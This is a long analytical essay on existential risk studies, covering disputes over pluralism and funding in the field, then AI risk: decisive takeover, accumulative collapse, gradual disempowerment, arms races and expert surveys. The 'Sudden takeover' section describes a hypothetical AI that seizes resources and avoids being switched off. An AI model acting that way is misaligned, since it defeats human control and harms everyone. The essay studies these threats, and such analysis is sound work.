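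Boyd, whose work on island nations came up in the previous section, welcomed Cremer and Kemp's paper but was surprised to read that the techno-utopian approach was the field's paradigm. In five or six years of work on existential risk, he had never felt drawn to transhumanism or strong longtermism. He saw extinction as the most extreme case of the risks he had studied in healthcare, and had already called for citizen juries. As part of their evidence that the approach dominates, Cremer and Kemp compare the 1,046 citations of two of Bostrom's papers with the 24 of Liu and colleagues' paper on "boring apocalypses". They call the comparison imperfect. Bostrom's first paper came out about sixteen years before Liu's, and people can cite a definition without sharing the ethics behind it. The approach probably dominates the field's famous texts more than it does its researchers' beliefs.

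A grantmaker who replied to the post came away less confident in technological determinism, the idea that technology will advance whatever people decide, though they still thought advanced AI would be hard to stop. They also doubted how much the disputed values matter in practice. Someone with no interest in posthumans might want eight billion ordinary people to live on Earth for the next 100,000 years, and give future generations 1% of the weight of the present one. If people live for a century, that is 8 × 10¹² future lives, which count for as much as 8 × 10¹⁰ present ones, so the future still matters ten times as much as everyone alive today. This argument is strong for extinction, but it doesn't help with stagnation or surveillance, where people with different values would want different things.

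### The case for pluralism

Two years later, 18 researchers signed a more conciliatory proposal, the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*. It resulted from a workshop they had attended, held by the Oxford and Cambridge centres on 11–14 May 2023, and Futerman was the principal author. The signatories included Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute and Thorstad, who has criticised the field's calculations. They did not all endorse every point, and they didn't ask anyone to give up longtermism.

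The signatories offer four arguments for pluralism. The evidence is too thin to settle on one approach, so the field should pursue several. Disagreement can produce ideas that nobody would have had alone. Reducing risk is partly political, and people with different reasons for wanting the same policy can form a coalition. Finally, nobody can be certain which ethical theory is right. The signatories conclude that the power to support research should be spread through the community and not left to "a few actors and funders". They accept that this would take time and money, cause more conflict, require influential people to give up some power, and make it harder for the field to agree quickly on priorities.

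The first argument draws on Currie's *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, which compares research to a search through possible solutions. In a "cold" search, people try options close to what they already expect to work, while in a "hot" search they jump to distant ones. Most people asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 say 9, but the next number could also be 11, if the rule is "one, then the odd primes", or 2, if the numbers are the decimal digits of 359/2645. Someone who only searches cold will never consider these answers.

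Currie argues that modern science rewards cold searches. Researchers need their peers' approval to get funding, large central funders prefer safe projects with goals fixed in advance, and jobs are so scarce that three or four in every hundred British PhD students get a permanent university post. Cold searching works well when people know roughly where the answers are. But existential risk researchers study events that have never happened, in systems they can't isolate, and they aren't sure which dangers to look for. Currie concludes that their incentives should favour exploration, though he calls his list of the causes of conservatism speculative and leaves the remedies to later work.

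The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much exploration the field needs. Exploration is worth less when a decision is near, because there is less time to use the findings. The argument is also in some tension with the signatories' wish for more contact between approaches. Currie describes a model by Kevin Zollman in which scientists choose between two methods without knowing which is better. When they see fewer of one another's results, the group is more likely to keep trying both. Close contact can spread good ideas, but it can also lead everyone to give up on the same option too early.

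### Objections to the statement

Halstead, Futerman's opponent in the climate dispute, objected that the signatories praise difference without saying which differences they want. He noted that homophobia and support for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan are also underrepresented in the field, and he suspected that "diversity" in practice meant more left-wing politics. Futerman agreed that the field has to exclude some views, and said that a more plural community would be better placed to negotiate which ones. He also pointed to the range of signatories, and suggested that someone develop a conservative philosophy of existential risk based on Edmund Burke.

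Futerman is right that a field can have too little variety even if nobody knows the ideal amount. But letting the community set the field's boundary doesn't settle who should belong, since existing members will decide who else gets in. The uncertainty argument supports a better rule, that the field should include an approach if it might change a risk estimate or reveal a way to reduce risk, and if existing evidence doesn't rule the approach out. This rule favours including anthropologists and disaster researchers without supporting prejudice.

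Another commenter found the statement too vague to act on and asked for a list of neglected approaches. Futerman said it had to be vague to win broad support, and then gave examples. Researchers could map the causes of many catastrophes to find the best places to intervene, or study how to weaken the organisations that create the most risk. Funders could set a minimum standard and hold a lottery among the proposals that pass it. These examples answer the objection well, but they are Futerman's own, and the other signatories haven't committed to any of them.

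A third critic worried that selecting people on more criteria means selecting less strongly on each. In a simple model, applicants vary independently on k equally important qualities, and a funder picks those with the highest total. The average gain on each quality is 1/√k of what the funder could get by selecting for that quality alone. With four qualities, each gain is half as large, but the four together add up to twice the gain from one. So extra criteria are worthwhile if they measure something useful. Futerman replied that present criteria miss useful things, such as novelty. The critic largely accepted this for ideas, but still opposed using people's backgrounds as a reason to choose them over those with stronger applications. Futerman preferred measures such as mentoring, wider advertising and fellowships in poorer countries, which enlarge the pool without lowering the standard.

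A commenter familiar with the Cambridge centre warned that louder dissenters could crowd out quieter ones in a plural field. The commenter said the centre's most activist researchers had become its public face, although many colleagues were indifferent to their views or disagreed with them. Futerman, who admitted to being loud himself, replied that spreading funding more widely would help. Wider funding would help quiet groups survive, but it wouldn't bring them attention, and new funders may well notice the loud groups first.

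Halstead also saw a conflict between democratic control and respect for expertise, for example if most voters rejected climate science. Futerman admitted that he had not resolved this, and doubted that anyone can be an expert on events that have never occurred. He added that the statement calls only for a discussion of the role of peer review. That is enough to defend the statement, which doesn't propose putting findings to a vote. Cremer and Kemp need a fuller answer. Their separation of facts from values provides most of it, since researchers would estimate how likely a disaster is and citizens would decide which risks are worth taking. The division can't be perfect, because they also say that risk analysis always involves some value judgements.

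### What has changed since 2023

The field has since lost its oldest major centre. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising funds or hiring from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew its remaining contracts. The institute closed in April 2024, less than a year after it co-hosted the pluralism workshop. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported that Bostrom complained of a "pressure to conform". The closure weakened the institutional base of the techno-utopian approach, but did not in itself make the field more plural. It also shows that universities can steer the field alongside funders, since the faculty could end an institute that, according to the EA Forum (2024), had received over $20 million from Open Philanthropy by 2022.

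Cambridge has moved closer to what the signatories wanted. The University of Cambridge's job notice *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)* (2024) describes the centre's new MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience as the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies, with a first intake in October 2025. The university says students learn to work with many disciplines and to evaluate them "from different ethical and epistemological points of view". It is also taking applications for a PhD in the subject, to start in October 2027. The teaching is pluralist, but graduates will still need research funding.

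Funding remains concentrated, at least in AI safety, which has the best figures. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of estimates from mid-2026, lists about $550 million in grants for 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $400 million of this, or almost three-quarters. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A standard measure of concentration divides 1 by the sum of the squares of the funders' shares to give the equivalent number of equal-sized funders, which was less than two for 2025.

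The forecasts for 2026 are more balanced. Coefficient Giving's share falls to a little over half as Longview Philanthropy grows and the OpenAI Foundation starts making grants, but the equivalent number is still below three. The OpenAI Foundation may not add much independence, since it owns a large stake in an AI company. More funders also don't guarantee more topics. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, gave 86% of its $34 million to AI and 7% to biosecurity. The rest went to all other causes, including fertility and other catastrophic risks.

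In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) argues for more large funders. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan, which is the kind of caution Cremer described. Lewars runs a donor advisory service and a fund, and acknowledges the conflict of interest. He also presents the main objection, the unilateralist's curse, which is that a harmful project can go ahead if only one funder misjudges it. If each funder has an independent 5% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of ten does is 40%.

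By the same arithmetic, having more funders helps good projects that look strange. If each funder independently has a 20% chance of recognising a project's merit, ten funders give it an 89% chance of support. Lewars proposes a handful of large funders who share their assessments, which should catch some harmful projects but would also make the funders' judgements less independent. His test for concentration is whether another funder could take over if a project's main funder withdrew, and he says that for many organisations none could.

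## What the third wave implies for work on AI risk

Beard and Torres discuss AI only briefly in their history of the field. They write that earlier researchers concentrated on the control problem, or how to make sure that a machine far more intelligent than people has goals that match human values. Newer work has also found "medium-term" risks, including malicious use, that arise as increasingly powerful AI systems interact with society.

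Beard and Torres also question Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If so, nobody can permanently prevent a dangerous kind of AI, and the best plan is to make it safe. They ask why humanity couldn't stop research that is likely to end in doom, given that it hasn't driven itself extinct by collective suicide or by refusing to have children. The comparison is weak, because hardly anyone wants those things, while companies and governments expect to gain a great deal from advanced AI. But the conjecture includes no dates, so even if it is true, a ten-year pause could be worth having if safety researchers used the time well.

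Futerman has suggested that a more plural field would have explored pausing AI sooner. This is plausible, since the techno-utopian approach leaves little room for stopping a technology. He doesn't expect pluralism to help everywhere, and doubts that purely technical work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) gains much from belonging to existential risk studies. He also notes that the systemic view already fits the intelligence explosion, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research, producing better systems that speed it up further. Both sides therefore accept that feedback loops matter, but disagree about whether to focus mainly on those inside AI development or those connecting AI to the economy and the state.

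### Sudden takeover and slow erosion

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the familiar scenario "decisive". In it, someone gives a superintelligent system a goal, such as making paperclips. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system has more resources and isn't switched off, so it acquires computers, money and control of infrastructure. Each gain makes the next one easier, and nothing else is strong enough to stop it. The catastrophe has a single source, spreads everywhere and happens quickly.

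In an "accumulative" catastrophe, many AI systems cause smaller harms that interact. No single harm threatens civilisation, but together they weaken its ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices give attackers a way into critical networks. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow, and people who no longer trust official information resist efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

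In this account, erosion matters because it makes an ordinary shock more likely to start an irreversible collapse. Suppose five serious shocks occur, each with a 1% chance of starting one. The chance that at least one does is 4.9%. If years of accumulated damage raise the chance per shock to 5%, the total rises to 22.6%. Nobody knows the real figures, and if the chance per shock were one in a million, even a fivefold increase would add very little risk.

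Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That connection explains how a crisis could reach every country, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and the pandemic didn't cause a collapse. She wants researchers to test the accumulative hypothesis with simulations, and sees no inherent reason to think it less plausible than the decisive one.

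### Losing influence without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment can happen without a hostile machine or a triggering disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because the systems can't run without them. If AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for people, they lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their deliberate influence weakens too.

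In the economy, firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Wages have long made up around 60% of GDP in the United States. Suppose they fell to 6% while the economy grew tenfold. Workers would earn as much in total as before, but businesses would have less reason to cater to them because wages would be a much smaller share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative" disempowerment. It becomes "absolute" if AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford what they need to live.

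Something similar could happen to governments. States that live on oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits might do the same. Automated police and soldiers would also remove the possibility that human ones refuse an order. Measures that help in one area can do harm in another. For example, if the state pays an income to everyone who has lost their job, they keep their spending power but come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes or their work.

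None of this requires an AI system to disobey its owner, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Their argument and Kasirzadeh's are both systemic in the third-wave sense, whether or not these researchers would accept the label. They attribute the danger to connections and weakened safeguards, and would expect it even if each system looked tolerable on its own.

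Disempowerment is existential only if it is permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people must have lost their influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic means of regaining it. Delegating decisions to machines doesn't meet this test. Evidence about individual users can't establish whether disempowerment is existential. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in real use of language models, and it treats the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe as a more permanent and structural form.

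Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both scenarios contain only feedback that increases the danger, when in reality people would notice what was happening, organise and fight back. The objection is partly unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues explain that resistance might fail if companies used their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion. But they don't show that it would fail. Jedlička adds that the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause a social rupture before the technology arrives. A backlash might slow AI down, or start a conflict that makes cooperation harder.

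### Races between states

Futerman has also worked on competition over AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the argument that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. They accept its two assumptions for the sake of argument. The first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous:

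- **War:** a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished.
- **Loss of control:** a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it, and a race leaves less time to develop safeguards.
- **Concentration of power:** whoever controlled the system could escape the checks of democratic government at home.

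Many people treat such races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call this one a trust dilemma, because each side would prefer mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. How much trust a state needs depends on what is at stake. Let *a* be what it gains by holding back instead of racing when its rival also holds back, and *b* what it loses by holding back when its rival races. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the state should do so when

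*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If *b* is nine times as large as *a*, the state has to be more than 90% sure that its rival will hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman put so much weight on verification. They think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That looks optimistic, because the companies with the most advanced systems also sell AI to the public and can use the same chips for both. A leader who is confident of controlling superintelligence may also see no gain in mutual restraint, in which case *a* is negative and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

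Katzke and Futerman repeated their case for a wider audience in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025). A race could also worsen dangers that have little to do with AI. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

The phrase "third wave" has a separate meaning in AI safety. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) uses it for a stage at which the movement has to operate on the scale of governments and mass politics. He warns that well-meaning movements can do great harm at that scale, and argues that environmentalists caused climate change by blocking nuclear power. That is an exaggeration, and he told his audience to take such claims at about 80% of their strength. He wants AI regulation to have strong checks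 and balances, like a constitution, so that it prevents both anarchy and concentrated power. Beard and Torres use "third wave" for a way of doing research, but it also leads to questions about institutions.

### An illustration from software security

An imagined case, not taken from the third-wave literature, shows how the vocabulary of disaster research might apply to AI. Security researchers use AI models to audit a programming language used by a large share of websites, and find two serious flaws. The language's developers release emergency fixes, but word of the flaws has already leaked.

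The hazard is an attacker who might exploit the flaws, perhaps also with AI. The vulnerability is the flaws, and the exposure is the huge number of internet-facing sites that run the software. The response includes the fixes and any limits site owners put on access until they install them. The leak makes a slow response more harmful, because attackers can start work before most sites are safe.

AI reduces the vulnerability here by helping defenders find the flaws, but it increases the hazard by making attacks easier. Better-aligned models might refuse to help attackers, but that wouldn't get any websites updated. An incident like this would be far from an existential catastrophe, though, and its attackers are human.

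### If there is little time left

A superintelligent attacker would be different. An intelligence explosion could produce one quickly once AI can replace the best human AI researchers, so it matters a great deal how soon AI can do that.

If superintelligence is only a year or two away, a hazard-first researcher has a strong case for putting most of the effort into misalignment. New institutions take years to build and may arrive too late. Resilience may not help either. Food reserves work against a volcanic winter, but a superintelligent adversary could study people's defences and find a way round them. Liu and colleagues concede that vulnerability hardly matters for the most extreme hazards, and misaligned superintelligence could be one of them. A reliably aligned AI could also help people deal with many other dangers.

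Third-wave ideas can even support this conclusion. Beard and Torres describe a way of ranking dangers by how many people and generations they affect, how soon they will arrive, and how hard they are to avoid. In 2020 they thought this method ranked environmental and political problems above more distant and speculative ones. If transformative AI is a year or two away, it scores highly on the first two criteria, and on the third unless governments slow it down.

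On the systemic view, a safety method helps only if developers use it. Suppose researchers have a 60% chance of finding a good enough method in time, and the leading developers would have a 20% chance of adopting it. The chance of success is then 12%. Raising the chance of finding a method by ten percentage points brings this to 14%, while raising the chance of adoption by ten points brings it to 18%. The comparison reverses if developers would almost certainly adopt a good method but researchers are unlikely to find one. The priority therefore depends on which chance is lower and which is easier to raise in the time left.

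The time left also depends partly on politics, since governments could slow development. Even if resilience is useless against a superintelligence, it may still help against the systems that come before it. A weaker misaligned system can do less damage if it has no access to power grids, laboratories or its own software. Disaster researchers would say that restricting this access reduces exposure, though many technical safety researchers would regard it as their own work.

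### What two surveys found

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

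Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. Five are especially relevant here:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

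These figures don't clearly favour either approach. Misalignment and competition score about the same, and the first category overlaps with misalignment because it includes harm from misaligned systems. The risk from competition falls by more than half with pragmatic efforts, the largest proportional drop in the table, which suggests the experts think people can do something about races. But Saeri and colleagues described these efforts in a single sentence, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

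The study also provides little evidence about extinction, since a loss of $100 billion is roughly 0.1% of annual world output. Saeri and colleagues warn against adding the risks together, and acknowledge that their experts have no record of accurate forecasting and may be unusually worried about AI. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. The researchers didn't ask which measures would work, so their results can't show where money would do the most good.

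A smaller survey in February 2026 did include questions about resources. The respondents were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. They also rated how spending should change, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average was +0.78 for the danger that people will use AI to seize power and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three fields that most needed significantly more resources, well behind advocacy and policy.

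The question was about extra resources, so these leaders may have thought that misalignment already receives a large share, not that it is the smaller danger. Those who expected AI to be able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, and those who expected this later leaned towards less. The median respondent gave such AI an even chance of arriving by 2033, and 22% gave it at least an even chance by 2030. If these timelines shortened, the group's priorities might change.

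The sample is narrow. A critic pointed out that the organisers had partly selected attendees for their outlook, and that widely read memos for the meeting had promoted work on human takeovers. The organisers accepted that this could have had some effect, but thought it was small. Combining extinction with disempowerment also hides a disagreement, because some respondents didn't think losing control would necessarily make the future bad.

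### Where the priorities meet and where they conflict

Both approaches support protecting advanced models from theft, making it harder to use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and giving developers less reason to cut corners. Both also have reason to favour verified limits on a race to superintelligence, because these would allow more time for research on misalignment and remove a cause of war, which concerns people worried about cascades. Kasirzadeh proposes combining central oversight of the most advanced AI with a network of bodies that watch for accumulating damage in particular sectors.

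The approaches differ more over what to do once people are using AI widely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work on gradual loss of control has to happen in society, by managing how people adopt AI and making sure they can meet their needs. This brings in labour law, taxation and political rights, which a technical alignment researcher could reasonably leave to others. Gradual loss of control also calls for different research. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists three priorities from Kulveit and colleagues: distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, finding the tipping points, and measuring which interventions work.

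The two approaches can conflict over how many projects should be allowed to build advanced AI. If a government allows only one or two closely supervised projects, it can monitor them more easily and reduce the pressure to race. But this also gives very few people enormous power, which is one of the outcomes that Katzke and Futerman, Ngo and most of the summit's respondents want to prevent. Such a regime would need outside inspectors and courts that could overrule the people running it, before the AI systems became powerful enough to make these checks meaningless.
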